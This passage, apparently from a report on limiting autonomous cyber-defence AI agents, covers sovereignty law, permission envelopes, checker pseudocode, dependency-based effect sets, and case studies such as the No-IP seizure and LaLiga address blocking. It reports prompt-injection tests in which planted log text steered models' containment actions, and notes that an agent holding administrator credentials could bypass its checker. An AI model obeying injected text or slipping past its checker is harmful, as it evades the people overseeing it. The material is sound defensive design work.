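Physical location is a poor technical boundary, but international law relies on it heavily. The best-known study of how that law applies to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Nineteen legal experts wrote the current edition, published in 2017, and it represents only their views, not those of NATO or any state.

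According to the manual, a state has sovereign authority over the "cyber infrastructure, persons, and cyber activities located within its territory". The server in Frankfurt is therefore under German authority, even if an American company owns it and a customer in Brazil rents it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly write, "In cyberspace, there is no stateless maneuver space." Ships and aircraft can use international waters and the airspace above them, but every server on land is in some state's territory or under some state's control.

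States disagree about what sovereignty forbids. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, which found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had stated a position, alone or through the European Union. Most treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom, with some American support, treats it as a principle that guides other rules but cannot itself be broken.

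Suppose a foreign military's cyber-defence agent enters a server in Lyon without permission and deletes one malicious program, with no other effect. According to CCDCOE, France has argued that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state breaches its sovereignty, so entry alone would be a breach. Most NATO members would probably consider the consequences too slight to be one. Britain holds that there is no separate rule of sovereignty, though the operation could still be unlawful if it amounted to coercive interference in another state's affairs.

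The disagreement extends beyond NATO. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel holds that existing law does not make clear whether operations against computers in another state violate that state's territorial sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russia and China, which favour strict national control over networks, with the United States and EU members, which favour an open global internet.

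These rules concern operations by states, and it is disputed whether a private company can violate sovereignty on its own. A military agent, however, may need to know which country a machine is in before it acts. If the agent estimates the country from the machine's network address, the legal check is only as reliable as that estimate.

### The closest substitute for a zone

The administrative domain is the closest substitute for geography. An opponent can seldom change who owns a machine, and ownership usually determines who may authorise the agent to act, who is responsible for its mistakes and who can undo them. An engagement zone also works mainly by assigning responsibility. However, each organisation has its own domain and there is no common map, so a domain is more like the fence around a base than a square on a shared grid.

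An agent limited to the defender's domain normally cannot strike at the source of an attack, because the attacker's server is outside it. Action outside the domain should therefore require a separate permission that is harder to get. Inside the domain, the agent can still disconnect machines, close accounts and block traffic, though even a block there can hurt an outsider, as the hospital example shows.

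A domain can also be too large to be a useful limit. The Defense Department's network includes smartphones, industrial control systems and equipment built into weapons, and nearly every employee uses it for some part of their work. Permission to act anywhere on it would resemble permission to search 100,000 square kilometres. A commander should therefore name a segment within the domain, S, and exclude its key terrain. If D is the administrative domain, the permitted places are

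P = D ∩ S

with the exclusions X₁ to Xₙ applied as before. D mainly settles who has the right to act, while S reduces how far the agent's actions are likely to spread.

The weakest part of this arrangement is the list of what belongs to D. The Amazon experiment identified 5,446 exploitable domain names, 105 of them among the 10,000 most popular. The causes included missing organisational controls and poor housekeeping, so even the owners of well-known sites can lose track of what they still hold. If a company gives up a cloud server but leaves its address on the agent's list, the agent may treat the next customer's server as the company's own. The list should identify machines by something a new customer does not inherit, such as a certificate the company issued and can cancel.

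## Writing and enforcing bounds for a cyber-defence agent

An agent that stays inside its owner's network can still do a lot of harm there, so its envelope has to limit actions as well as places. Six kinds of action cover most of what these agents do.

| Action | What it does | How to undo it | What the undo step does not bring back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Cuts connections to an address or port | Remove the block | Messages lost in the meantime |
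| Isolate a host | Cuts a machine off from everything but the security team's tools | Reconnect it | Work its user could not do |
| Disable an account | Stops a stolen password from working | Enable it again | Automatic jobs that failed without a login |
| Kill a process | Stops a running program | Start the program again | Unsaved data |
| Restore a machine | Replaces its software with a clean copy | None, unless someone saved the disk first | Recent files, and evidence of the attack |
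| Deploy a decoy | Offers a fake service that delays and exposes an intruder | Remove it | Very little |

### Fixed lists and free commands

Researchers train many defence agents in simulators, where the agent picks each action from a numbered list. The CAGE Challenges, a series of simulated contests in network defence, are a common test. The first has 54 actions, according to *Ask the Expert* (2026). Two apply to the whole network and four to each of 13 machines. The second challenge also has 13 machines, but *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) counts 145 actions, because the defender can choose between decoys for different services.

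An agent with a fixed list of actions can take only the actions on that list. If the list has no "delete" entry, the agent cannot delete anything, whatever it has learned. Designers can also hide actions whose preconditions do not hold, a method called masking, which *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) discusses. More detailed actions give the agent more ways to respond, but they lengthen the list and make training harder.

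An agent limited to a few ordinary actions can still do a lot of damage by repeating them. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested agents in the fourth CAGE Challenge, where five agents defend a network together for 500 steps. Agents trained only to maximise their score restored machines between 311 and 430 times per episode on average, and each restore takes a machine offline.

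A language-model agent with a command line can issue any command its account permits, including ones nobody foresaw, rather than choosing from a fixed list. This helps against new kinds of attack, but it makes the agent hard to limit by filtering its commands, because two commands with the same effect can look very different.

Several recent prototypes let the model choose an action but not write the command. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model picks one of six actions, such as "block IP" or "disable user", and supplies a target. Ordinary software then checks the target and fills in a command template. One of the six actions is a custom script, which would allow actions outside the list if the software did not also take the script from a template.

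An agent limited to a list of actions can still choose badly from it. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models that were current in January 2026 a few tools for isolating machines, blocking domains and resetting users. Depending on the model, 45% to 82.5% of the simulated incidents included at least one wrong containment action. The models had looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but often acted against something harmless as well. Newer models may do better, but an envelope has to limit the harm from this kind of error.

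### REGARD and the place of the check

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) set out rules of engagement for defence software before most of today's language-model agents existed. It builds on the autonomous intelligent cyberdefence agent (AICA), an architecture whose components work in a loop. Sensors monitor the network, an analysis component looks for threats, a planning component proposes a response and an execution component carries it out, all using a shared store of knowledge. REGARD sits between planning and execution, so every proposal has to pass through it.

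An expert who knows the organisation writes the rules, which specify the actions the agent may take alone, those that need a person's confirmation and those it may never take. REGARD denies any proposal that matches no rule, and if several rules match, it applies the most restrictive one. In the team's example, one rule forbids deletions under the folder /users and another allows them in /users/admin, so REGARD blocks deletions in both folders.

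Prohibitions therefore work like the exclusions in the formula for the envelope. The drawback is that the expert cannot add a narrow exception to a broad ban and has to rewrite the ban instead. Because actions are denied by default, the expert also has to write a rule permitting every action the agent might need.

The team demonstrated four rules, two for a website and two for network equipment, and reported no performance figures. The rules had no fields for a time limit or a cap, though an optional add-on function could have supplied them.

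### Building the envelope

An envelope first needs an inventory of the organisation's machines and accounts. Each machine's entry should give an identifier that a later owner would not inherit, a class such as "workstation", and the person responsible for the machine. The envelope then needs a catalogue that defines each action exactly, because "isolate" may or may not leave the security team's own connection open. Someone can set limits for each action only after both are in place.

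Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 machines: 1,600 workstations, 340 ordinary servers, 8 identity servers that check passwords, and 52 safety systems that shut down equipment in an emergency. Its envelope might look like this.

| Action | Permitted on | Exclusions | Longest duration | Most at once | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Workstations | Identity servers, safety systems | 30 minutes | 20 | Ordinary servers; a 21st workstation |
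| Block traffic | Outside addresses | Listed suppliers | 60 minutes | 50 | Any longer block |
| Disable an account | Staff accounts | Emergency accounts | 30 minutes | 10 | Administrators' accounts |
| Kill a process | Workstations | Listed business programs | Immediate | 20 an hour | Any process on an ordinary server |
| Restore a machine | Nothing | Identity servers, safety systems | – | 0 | Every other restore |
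| Deploy a decoy | Unused addresses | The safety systems' segment | 7 days | 30 | Decoys outside the workstation segments |

Most columns match terms in the formula. The permitted machines and exclusions correspond to P, C and X, and the largest number corresponds to N. Duration is a little different from T, the permitted times. New attacks have to stop when a kill box closes, but an isolation continues until something reverses it. The limit therefore has to cover how long the isolation lasts as well as when the agent may decide to impose it.

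Someone also has to set I, the evidence required. For instance, the agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) cannot give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.

A limit of "at most 20 at once" does not cap the total. If each isolation lasts 30 minutes, the agent can isolate 40 workstations an hour and 960 a day, more than half of the manufacturer's workstations. The manufacturer therefore adds a daily limit of 60. It also requires approval to isolate the same machine twice in 24 hours, since otherwise the agent could keep a machine isolated for a week by repeating the request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends limits on both bursts and running totals. Koutidis and colleagues enforce a waiting period before their software repeats an action against the same target.

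### The permission check

The check needs no artificial intelligence. In outline, it looks like this:

```
check(request):
    if the action is not in the catalogue:           REFUSE
    if the target is not in the inventory:           REFUSE
    if the target is excluded for this action:       REFUSE

    limits = catalogue[action]
    if the target's class is not permitted:          ASK
    if the duration is longer than limits.longest:   ASK
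    if the evidence does not meet limits.criteria:   ASK
    if the agent did this to the same target
       in the past 24 hours:                         ASK

    in one uninterrupted step:
        if active_count >= limits.at_once:           ASK
        if daily_count  >= limits.per_day:           ASK
        add 1 to both counts

    start the timer for the undo step
    carry out the action
```

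ASK holds the request until the analyst on duty approves it. REFUSE stops it and alerts the analyst, who can still act through a personal account. Outside addresses are not in the manufacturer's inventory, so for blocks on them the second line would instead check the address against the list of suppliers.

The checker has to check the count and update it in one step. If the limit is 20, 19 workstations are already isolated and two requests arrive together, separate checks could approve both and bring the total to 21. A single checker can keep one count for any number of agents, whereas a drone swarm that has split into separate groups cannot keep a shared count. But if the checker fails, no agent can act, so an intruder has a good reason to attack it.

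The order of the last two lines also matters. If the software crashes between them, it leaves a timer with nothing to undo. If they were reversed, a crash at the same point could leave a machine isolated until somebody noticed.

### Three alerts

At 09:12 a workstation in the purchasing department starts renaming hundreds of shared files a minute, a common sign of ransomware. A second sensor reports an unknown program on the same machine. Three other workstations are already isolated and this one has not been isolated today, so the request to isolate it passes and the timer starts. An analyst confirms the infection at 09:25 and takes over the isolation.

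If nobody had looked by 09:42, the timer would have reconnected an infected machine. The time limit protects the user from a mistaken isolation, but ending isolation by default is risky because everyone else loses protection if the machine is infected. The manufacturer could have the timer call an analyst after 20 minutes, or reconnect the machine only to a quarantine segment.

At 11:40 an identity server starts sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar outside address. The agent requests isolation and the checker refuses. The analyst finds that the IT department has begun backing up to a new supplier without telling the security team. Isolating the server could have kept many of the staff from logging in, so the exclusion was right. If an intruder had been copying the password database, the refusal would have delayed isolation, though the agent could still have blocked the outside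 address for an hour.

At 02:00 the next morning, the bounds prevent the agent from stopping a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm has infected 26 workstations, and isolating all of them at once would stop the outbreak. The agent isolates 20. The other six requests meet every condition except the cap, so they go to an analyst, who is asleep. If the number of infected machines still connected doubles every five minutes, it rises from six to 24 by 02:10 and to 384 by 02:30, when the first 20 isolations also expire.

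A cap of 200 would have prevented this, but the cap is meant to limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose a faulty update makes the detection software label the company's own spreadsheet program as malicious on all 1,600 workstations. With a cap of 20, 20 people lose their connection at a time. With a cap of 200, 200 do, and without a cap everyone does.

One compromise is a second cap of 200, both per day and at any one time, that applies only if the evidence shows an unapproved program copying itself between machines. A false label on a spreadsheet program would not produce that evidence.

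### Keeping the bounds out of the model's reach

Writing these limits into the model's instructions would be the easiest way to impose them, but the model can also treat text in log entries, emails and file names as instructions, and an intruder may have written some of that text. In Barnes's tests, planted text that imitated ordinary security work influenced the models' actions 15% to 25% of the time, while crude attempts rarely worked.

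Screening the text helps. Koutidis and colleagues hid 200 hostile or forbidden requests in log entries. Their model detected 25% of them by itself and 94.5% with a screening program around it, which still left 11 undetected. With the program, the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

*SoK* recommends treating the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals take effect only through software that enforces the policy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar point about mistakes that no attacker caused, saying that limits enforced by the system hold even if the agent "misinterprets the user's intent".

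An agent with an administrator's password could bypass the software that checks its requests. The agent should therefore hold only a credential for sending requests to the checker, and the checker should hold the credentials that change the network. Those credentials should also have narrow permissions. If the account that isolates machines has no rights over the 52 safety systems, a bug in the exclusion list cannot disconnect them. Credentials are poorly suited to limiting how many machines are isolated at once, so the checker has to enforce the limit of 20.

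The agent's credential should also expire after a short time, such as ten minutes, unless another service renews it. The operator can then withdraw the agent's authority by stopping the renewals, and it ends within ten minutes even if no message reaches the agent. Anyone who copies the credential can use it for ten minutes at most. Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose, as it would for a short grant of fire authority, so each renewal should depend on a condition, such as an analyst being on duty or the agent's recent actions having passed review.

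When an agent's credential expires, the agent can take no new actions, but its earlier ones remain in effect. If the undo step used the same credential, a machine isolated at minute nine could not be reconnected automatically at minute 39. The undo timer therefore needs separate authority that lasts longer. Short-lived credentials also depend on the service that issues them. An intruder who shuts that service down disables the agent within minutes, and one who takes control of it can issue new credentials, which is one more reason to keep agents away from identity servers.

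Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built a checking layer of this kind and let it act on a simulated network. Each agent consists of three files: a list of actions it may request, a prompt and some facts about the network. The model can read a limited number of records but cannot change anything. It must end with a structured report, and the software acts only if the report has the required fields and the requested action is on the agent's list.

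They ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, using three models:

- In 13 trials the software accepted the report and blocked the intruder's connection, between 26 and 76 seconds after the first prompt. The attack got no further than the first machine and no files were stolen.
- In four trials the software rejected the model's answer because it contained no proper report.
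- In one trial the report was valid, but the model did not confirm an attack, so nothing happened.

In the five trials without a block, the intruder infected seven machines and stole four files.

The blocks themselves were accurate. In one trial, monitoring data and malware traffic were going to different ports at the same address. The agent named the malware's port, so the software blocked only that port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring as well.

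The trials tested the report format much more than the limit on actions, because no model requested an action that was not on its list. The network also had no attack-free periods in which to count mistaken blocks. The design also requires the target to appear in the evidence the model has seen, but the researchers checked this only after the trials. Until the software checks this before acting, a model could name a harmless address as the target in a correctly formatted report.

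A second model can help with judgements that fixed rules don't cover, provided that it cannot loosen the rules. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a prototype for vehicle security, an action must pass the fixed rules and then a separate model's check that it serves the stated objective. If an intruder manipulates that model into approving every action, the fixed rules still apply.

Koutidis and colleagues' live test shows that no such layer can fix a poor choice among permitted actions. The model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 simulated alerts, and the team held them all for manual approval. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block an attacker's address. One was a proposal to kill a process, but the target it gave was not a process number, so the software would have rejected it. The other four responded to the abuse of a valid account by proposing to block the attacker's address instead of disabling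 the account. Those four were within the bounds, but an intruder who still has a working password can return from another address.

### What bounds cost

Silva measured how much protection an agent gives up when it must stay within a budget. Each episode allowed 50 restores, 20 firewall changes and 10 restores without visible evidence of an attack. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

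| Defender | Average score | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for score | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| The same design with budgets | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| A more elaborate design with budgets | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| No action | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |

The budgets worked, with the second agent exceeding the restore limit in only 2 of 600 episodes, but it scored slightly worse than a defender that did nothing. Silva argues that an agent that always breaks its budget cannot be deployed, however well it scores. That is reasonable, but there is also little point in deploying an agent that defends no better than doing nothing.

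These figures do not show that a limit of 50 restores makes defence impossible. The second agent used less than a third of its restores, so something else held it back, perhaps the other two budgets or a training method that penalised every action with a significant downside. In the original contest, a hand-written program scored about −113. Silva's scores are not directly comparable with the program's, and the published results lack the records needed to check whether it would have stayed within the budgets. Still, the contest suggests that choosing actions carefully matters more than having many available.

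A restriction can also improve the defence. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and let language models dismiss alerts they judged harmless. The models dismissed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and limited which of the others the model could dismiss. With these rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated worlds, but it dismissed four attacks in three further worlds.

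The two results differ because Canale's rules removed decisions that the model made badly, whereas Silva's budgets discouraged actions that were sometimes needed. Barbieri and colleagues ran no trials without their checking layer, so they could not measure how much it hindered the defence. It may have hindered it in one rejected run, where the model produced eight well-formed reports along the way but left the report out of its final answer, and the attack succeeded. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but could also have meant acting on a conclusion that the model had since abandoned.

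### Fast attackers and reversible actions

Critics can argue that tight bounds favour the attacker, who needs no permission. Most of the delay comes from the model and the people who approve requests, since the check itself is a few comparisons against stored lists and should take milliseconds. Koutidis and colleagues' system took 19 to 58 seconds to get from an alert to a proposed action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, which is plausible only if the person is already watching the screen. At 02:00, approval could take half an hour.

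Responding faster can lead to more mistakes. In Barnes's tests, where each incident lasted up to 15 steps, GPT-5.2 first tried to contain the attack at step 4.1 on average and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 on average and took at least one wrong action in 45%. But it contained nothing in more than a third of incidents, and the simulated attacker kept advancing while it investigated.

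The usual reply to the critics is to set wide bounds for actions that are easy to reverse and narrow ones for the rest. A short calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, H the harm that prompt action prevents, and C the cost of acting by mistake. Acting is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

If H is £20,000 and a mistaken half-hour isolation costs £200, the agent should act whenever p is above about 1%. Wiping a machine with no saved copy of its disk, where a mistake costs £20,000, requires p to be above 50%.

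Vallabhaneni and colleagues do not rely on this division. They also want actions to be reversible, but their system still needs a person's approval before it changes anything on the network.

Reversible actions still need a cap, partly because reversibility is a matter of degree. Reconnecting a workstation does not undo a missed delivery deadline, and 500 isolations that would each be harmless alone add up to an outage. The calculation also treats each machine separately and assumes that p is accurate, which Barnes's results give reason to doubt.

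An intruder can exhaust that cap with decoys, as an attacker can exhaust a missile battery's with cheap drones. If the manufacturer's agent isolates workstations on weak evidence, 20 staged infections will use up the cap before the real attack begins. Reserving five of the 20 isolations for cases with strong evidence would make this harder.

Wide bounds on isolation also make narrow bounds on restoring easier to accept. If the agent isolates a workstation at 02:00 and the on-call analyst extends the time limit, the machine can stay isolated until someone decides in the morning whether to wipe it. This does not work for identity servers, because isolating one can disrupt the company almost as much as wiping it. During a fast attack on those eight machines, the agent can block an outside address or disable a staff account, but anything more has to wait for a person.

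## Permitted actions whose effects leave the bounds

An envelope limits where an agent acts, but the effects of those actions can cause harm outside it. The agent's permission check compares the machine named in a request with the inventory and the exclusions. It does not check which other machines rely on that one, so a permitted action can stop a system the agent must never touch.

### Collateral damage estimation

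Bombs raise the same problem, because the blast from a bomb aimed at one building can reach the next. Before an attack, American planners predict the harm to civilians and their property using a method called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced, describes the steps.

An analyst starts with the weapon's collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the warhead's main effects with the likely errors in aiming and in locating the target. If no protected building or other civilian object lies within that distance of the target, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up through as many as five levels. Each level adds restrictions, such as requiring a more accurate weapon or a fuze that bursts the bomb underground. At the fifth, the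 analyst estimates how many civilians the attack would kill or injure.

At the first three levels, the radius ends where someone standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Planners can draw this line because blast and fragments weaken with distance. If a bomb's radius is 200 metres, an analyst can treat a house two kilometres away as safe without knowing who lives there or what they do.

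The method does not account for weapons that malfunction, unpredictable passers-by, or secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off a hidden store of ammunition. It also cannot correct a wrong choice of target, which, according to the instruction, causes most collateral damage incidents.

On a network, most harm beyond the target resembles a secondary explosion, since it spreads through connections the planner may not know about. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no joint method for estimating this harm. They noted that "a thousand miles of physical distance" may matter less than the number of links to the next machine. But a number of links can't be used like a blast radius, because an outage can be as complete five links from the target as it is one link away.

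### Effect sets

A better substitute is a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each service to every service that relies on it. If an action stops service a, its effect set E(a) contains a and everything that can be reached from a by following the arrows. Let B be the services that the agent is allowed to disrupt. The ordinary check requires only that a is in B. The stricter rule is

permit the action only if E(a) ⊆ B

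which means that the whole effect set must lie inside the bounds.

Suppose a water company runs five services. Its agent may isolate any of them except the pump controller.

| Service to isolate | Relies on | Effect set | Ordinary check | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time server | Nothing | All five | Permit | Refuse |
| Database | Time server | Database, billing, scheduler, pump controller | Permit | Refuse |
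| Billing | Database | Billing | Permit | Permit |
| Scheduler | Database | Scheduler, pump controller | Permit | Refuse |
| Pump controller | Scheduler | Pump controller | Refuse | Refuse |

At 03:00 the agent finds an intruder in the database and isolates the database. The scheduler can no longer read the water levels, so it stops sending instructions, and the pumps stop. The agent never sent a command to the pump controller, and its log shows a single permitted action.

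The effect rule would have prevented this, but it would also have left the agent able to isolate only billing. Most organisations have a few shared services that nearly everything relies on, so the rule could make an agent almost useless.

Engineers can relax it by recording how long each service can run without the service it depends on. If the pump controller stores six hours of instructions, isolating the database for 30 minutes stops only billing and the scheduler, two services the company has agreed to put at risk. The outage includes the time the database takes to recover. An analyst who extends the isolation needs to see the six-hour limit.

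Backups create the opposite problem. Suppose the company adds a second database and the scheduler can use either. Isolating one database no longer affects the pumps, so two requests checked separately would both pass, but isolating both databases would stop the pumps. In symbols, E({a, b}) can be larger than E(a) and E(b) combined. The checker therefore has to work out the combined effect of each new request and everything already isolated.

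### Why the map is incomplete

The rule can fail if the graph is missing an arrow. A program that runs once a month may leave no traffic to observe for weeks, and a supplier may read from a database without anyone having recorded the connection.

Outside the organisation, the agent can see an address but not everyone who depends on it. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), on a scheme for blocking pirate broadcasts in Italy, notes that one machine can host dozens of unrelated sites. The blocks were almost permanent, so they could also affect customers who later received a blocked address. Prado reports that in June 2025 the scheme was blocking 10,918 addresses. The blocks fully cut off 6,712 other domains, and the researchers confirmed more than 500 working websites unrelated to streaming.

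The number of domains that depend on a single address also varies widely. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) matched blocklists from security companies and volunteers against records of which domains use which addresses. Almost half of the matched addresses hosted a single domain, while fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. An agent could therefore make dozens of harmless blocks and reasonably earn its owner's trust before one block cut off thousands of sites. An opponent may also try to provoke an automatic response that does more harm than the original attack.

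### The No-IP seizure, 2014

In June 2014 Microsoft tried to disrupt two families of malicious software that criminals controlled through No-IP, a company that gives a fixed name to a computer whose address keeps changing. Many people used No-IP to reach home security cameras or small websites. A federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains so that it could divert the known bad traffic (Boscovich, 2014, *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*). Microsoft had named more than 18,400 hostnames to the court (Krebs on Security, 2014) and was supposed to let all other traffic through.

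To filter those names, Microsoft had to answer queries for every name in the 23 domains, and its servers failed. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) attributes the failure to a faulty configuration that could not handle billions of queries a day, while DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* suggests Microsoft had overestimated its capacity. Nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, and the websites and devices of 1.8 million customers became unreachable. EFF, an American digital rights group, called the seizure "99.6% overbroad".

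These totals come from No-IP, which was in a legal dispute with Microsoft at the time. A No-IP manager had earlier given Krebs a figure of about four million hostnames. Microsoft admitted only that "a number of" customers had lost service through a technical error. The exact scale of the outage is therefore uncertain.

The operation did hurt its intended targets. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike* reports Kaspersky's estimate that the operation affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the security company was tracking. But Microsoft could still have caused the outage with a perfect list of criminal hostnames, because it acted on a service that innocent users shared with the criminals.

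### Blocking during Spanish football matches

The Spanish case is better measured. In December 2024 a Barcelona court told internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate broadcasts of LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and the first blocks followed in February 2025. The league has said it blocks about 3,000 addresses every weekend, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams*.

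OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* gives an independent count for January to June 2026. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, compared connections made by volunteers in Spain with connections from Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed and fewer than 1% of attempts from Frankfurt did. It also looked for a forged security certificate that one provider was inserting. It then checked which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

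The blocks affected 554,507 domains, or about 6% of those tested. They included the pirate sites, but also those of the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo and several branches of Amnesty International. On several networks, blocking 4 to 20 addresses in an hour usually affected more than 400,000 domains.

The effect of each block depended on how the hosting company used its addresses. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served 18,592 of the affected domains, while 4,286 Amazon addresses together served 11,647.

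OONI probably missed some of the damage, even though the project was built to map which domains depended on which addresses. It could detect a block only if a volunteer had tested the address at the right time, and for blocks before 4 May it had to infer the affected domains from a later scan.

The time limit mostly worked, with blocks beginning shortly before kick-off and ending soon after the final whistle. In 2023, the European Union's intellectual property office had recommended limiting blocks in time and excluding addresses known to be shared. The blocks met the first recommendation but not the second, since they included Cloudflare's shared addresses, which accounted for about 90% of the affected domains.

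Short blocks can still add up. Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, reported that a consultant had lost access to his own company for 115 hours, presumably spread over many matches. Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reported that blocking had resumed with the new season. In December it was still affecting sites unrelated to football, according to ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026).

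LaLiga estimates that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year. According to the European office's 2023 paper, blocking an address may be the only practical option when a hosting company refuses to cooperate. These are reasons to block some addresses, but they are weak reasons to block one that tens of thousands of other sites share.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, had limits written into its code. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it was written mainly to attack one industrial control system, or a set of similar ones. Its sabotage code looked for a particular configuration of equipment. The worm was also set to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

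The limit on equipment appears to have held, since there is no well-documented case of Stuxnet sabotaging machinery outside its intended target. The worm itself spread much further. According to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011), researchers traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran. The stop date was still almost 21 months away, so it could not have prevented any of those infections.

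Stuxnet also had a cap, which let each infected flash drive infect only three computers. But each of those computers could infect more drives, so the cap did not limit the total number of infections.

Limits on target class are usually hard to apply, but this one held because the code could compare the equipment it encountered with an exact description. Nothing comparable confined the worm to one site, so owners elsewhere had to find and remove it, even if their machinery was never at risk. For a cyber-defence agent, the simplest precaution is to give it no ability to copy itself.

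### Trial runs and staged action

In a trial run, the agent records the actions it would have taken without taking them, and staff look for services that those actions would have interrupted. The water company could have discovered the link between the database and the pumps this way. Microsoft could have tested its servers with a realistic number of queries before taking over the domains. But a two-week trial will not reveal a payroll program that runs at the end of the month, and during an attack there may be no time to run another trial.

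Acting in stages limits the damage from whatever the trial missed. If Microsoft had taken over one domain first, a failure would have cut off about 217,000 hostnames instead of 5 million, assuming they were spread evenly across the domains. Servers that handled one domain might still have failed when the tenth was added, so each stage needs its own check.

However, the first stage warns the opponent. Microsoft persuaded the court to act in secret by arguing that the criminals would otherwise move to another provider. EFF replied that this justified keeping the plan from the criminals but not from No-IP, which could have explained how many innocent customers it had. When a worm spreads fast, waiting to check each stage may also do more harm than isolating systems by mistake.

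### Automatic undo

An agent can also reverse its action when an important service fails, without waiting for a timer. If the water company's checker monitored the pump controller, it could reconnect the database as soon as the pumps stopped. That would also reconnect the intruder, so reconnecting the database only to the scheduler would be safer.

This works only if the agent can detect the harm. When an internet provider in Spain blocks an address, it receives no automatic signal that the block has taken a charity's website offline.

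Undoing an action can also take longer than the action did. Microsoft said it had restored service by 6 a.m. on 1 July, the day after the seizure, but No-IP disputed this. Microsoft returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last one a day later, and the change then took up to 24 hours to spread through the internet's naming system. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that the last users came back online after nearly a week.

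Some harm lasted even longer. No-IP (2014) described a student whose newly published game stopped working during the outage and collected bad reviews. Apple took almost a week to approve an update, and the bad reviews remained after that.

### Caps on total impact

A cap on the number of actions would have achieved little in Spain, since 20 blocks could affect more than 400,000 domains. A cap on total impact counts the services affected instead. If A is the set of actions in force and w(s) is the importance of service s, the checker requires that

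the sum of w(s) over every s in E(A) is no more than L

where L is the largest total disruption that the owner will accept. Services that must never stop remain exclusions, because otherwise the agent could trade a pump controller for enough idle printers.

A simple rule would forbid blocking any address that serves more than 100 domains. On the 2020 figures, over 90% of the blocklisted addresses could still be blocked. The rule would work less well against pirates, who can choose to share Cloudflare's addresses with thousands of innocent sites.

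Software can also search for the least harmful combination of blocks. *Optimal Filtering of Malicious IP Sources* (2008) describes a method for choosing which ranges of addresses to block when a router can hold only a limited number of filters. On one list of attackers, the method reduced collateral damage by up to 85% compared with a standard way of grouping addresses. Another version of the method leaves some attackers unblocked when stopping them would cut off too many legitimate users.

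All these calculations count only known dependents. The checker should treat an unknown number as over the cap and send the request to an analyst, because treating it as zero would make the least understood addresses look the safest to block. The analyst may know no more than the agent, but can phone the service's owner, which Microsoft did not do before it took over No-IP's domains.

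## Defensive action on other people's computers

Hackers often attack through hijacked machines without their owners' knowledge. A defender that stays inside its own administrative domain can block such a machine but cannot remove the malware from it. In the United States, the FBI can do so with a judge's approval. These warrants are the closest thing on computer networks to fire authority granted in advance. Each one permits specific commands against a defined class of machines for a set period, and the judge may sign it before the FBI has a complete list of the machines.

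### The rule behind the warrants

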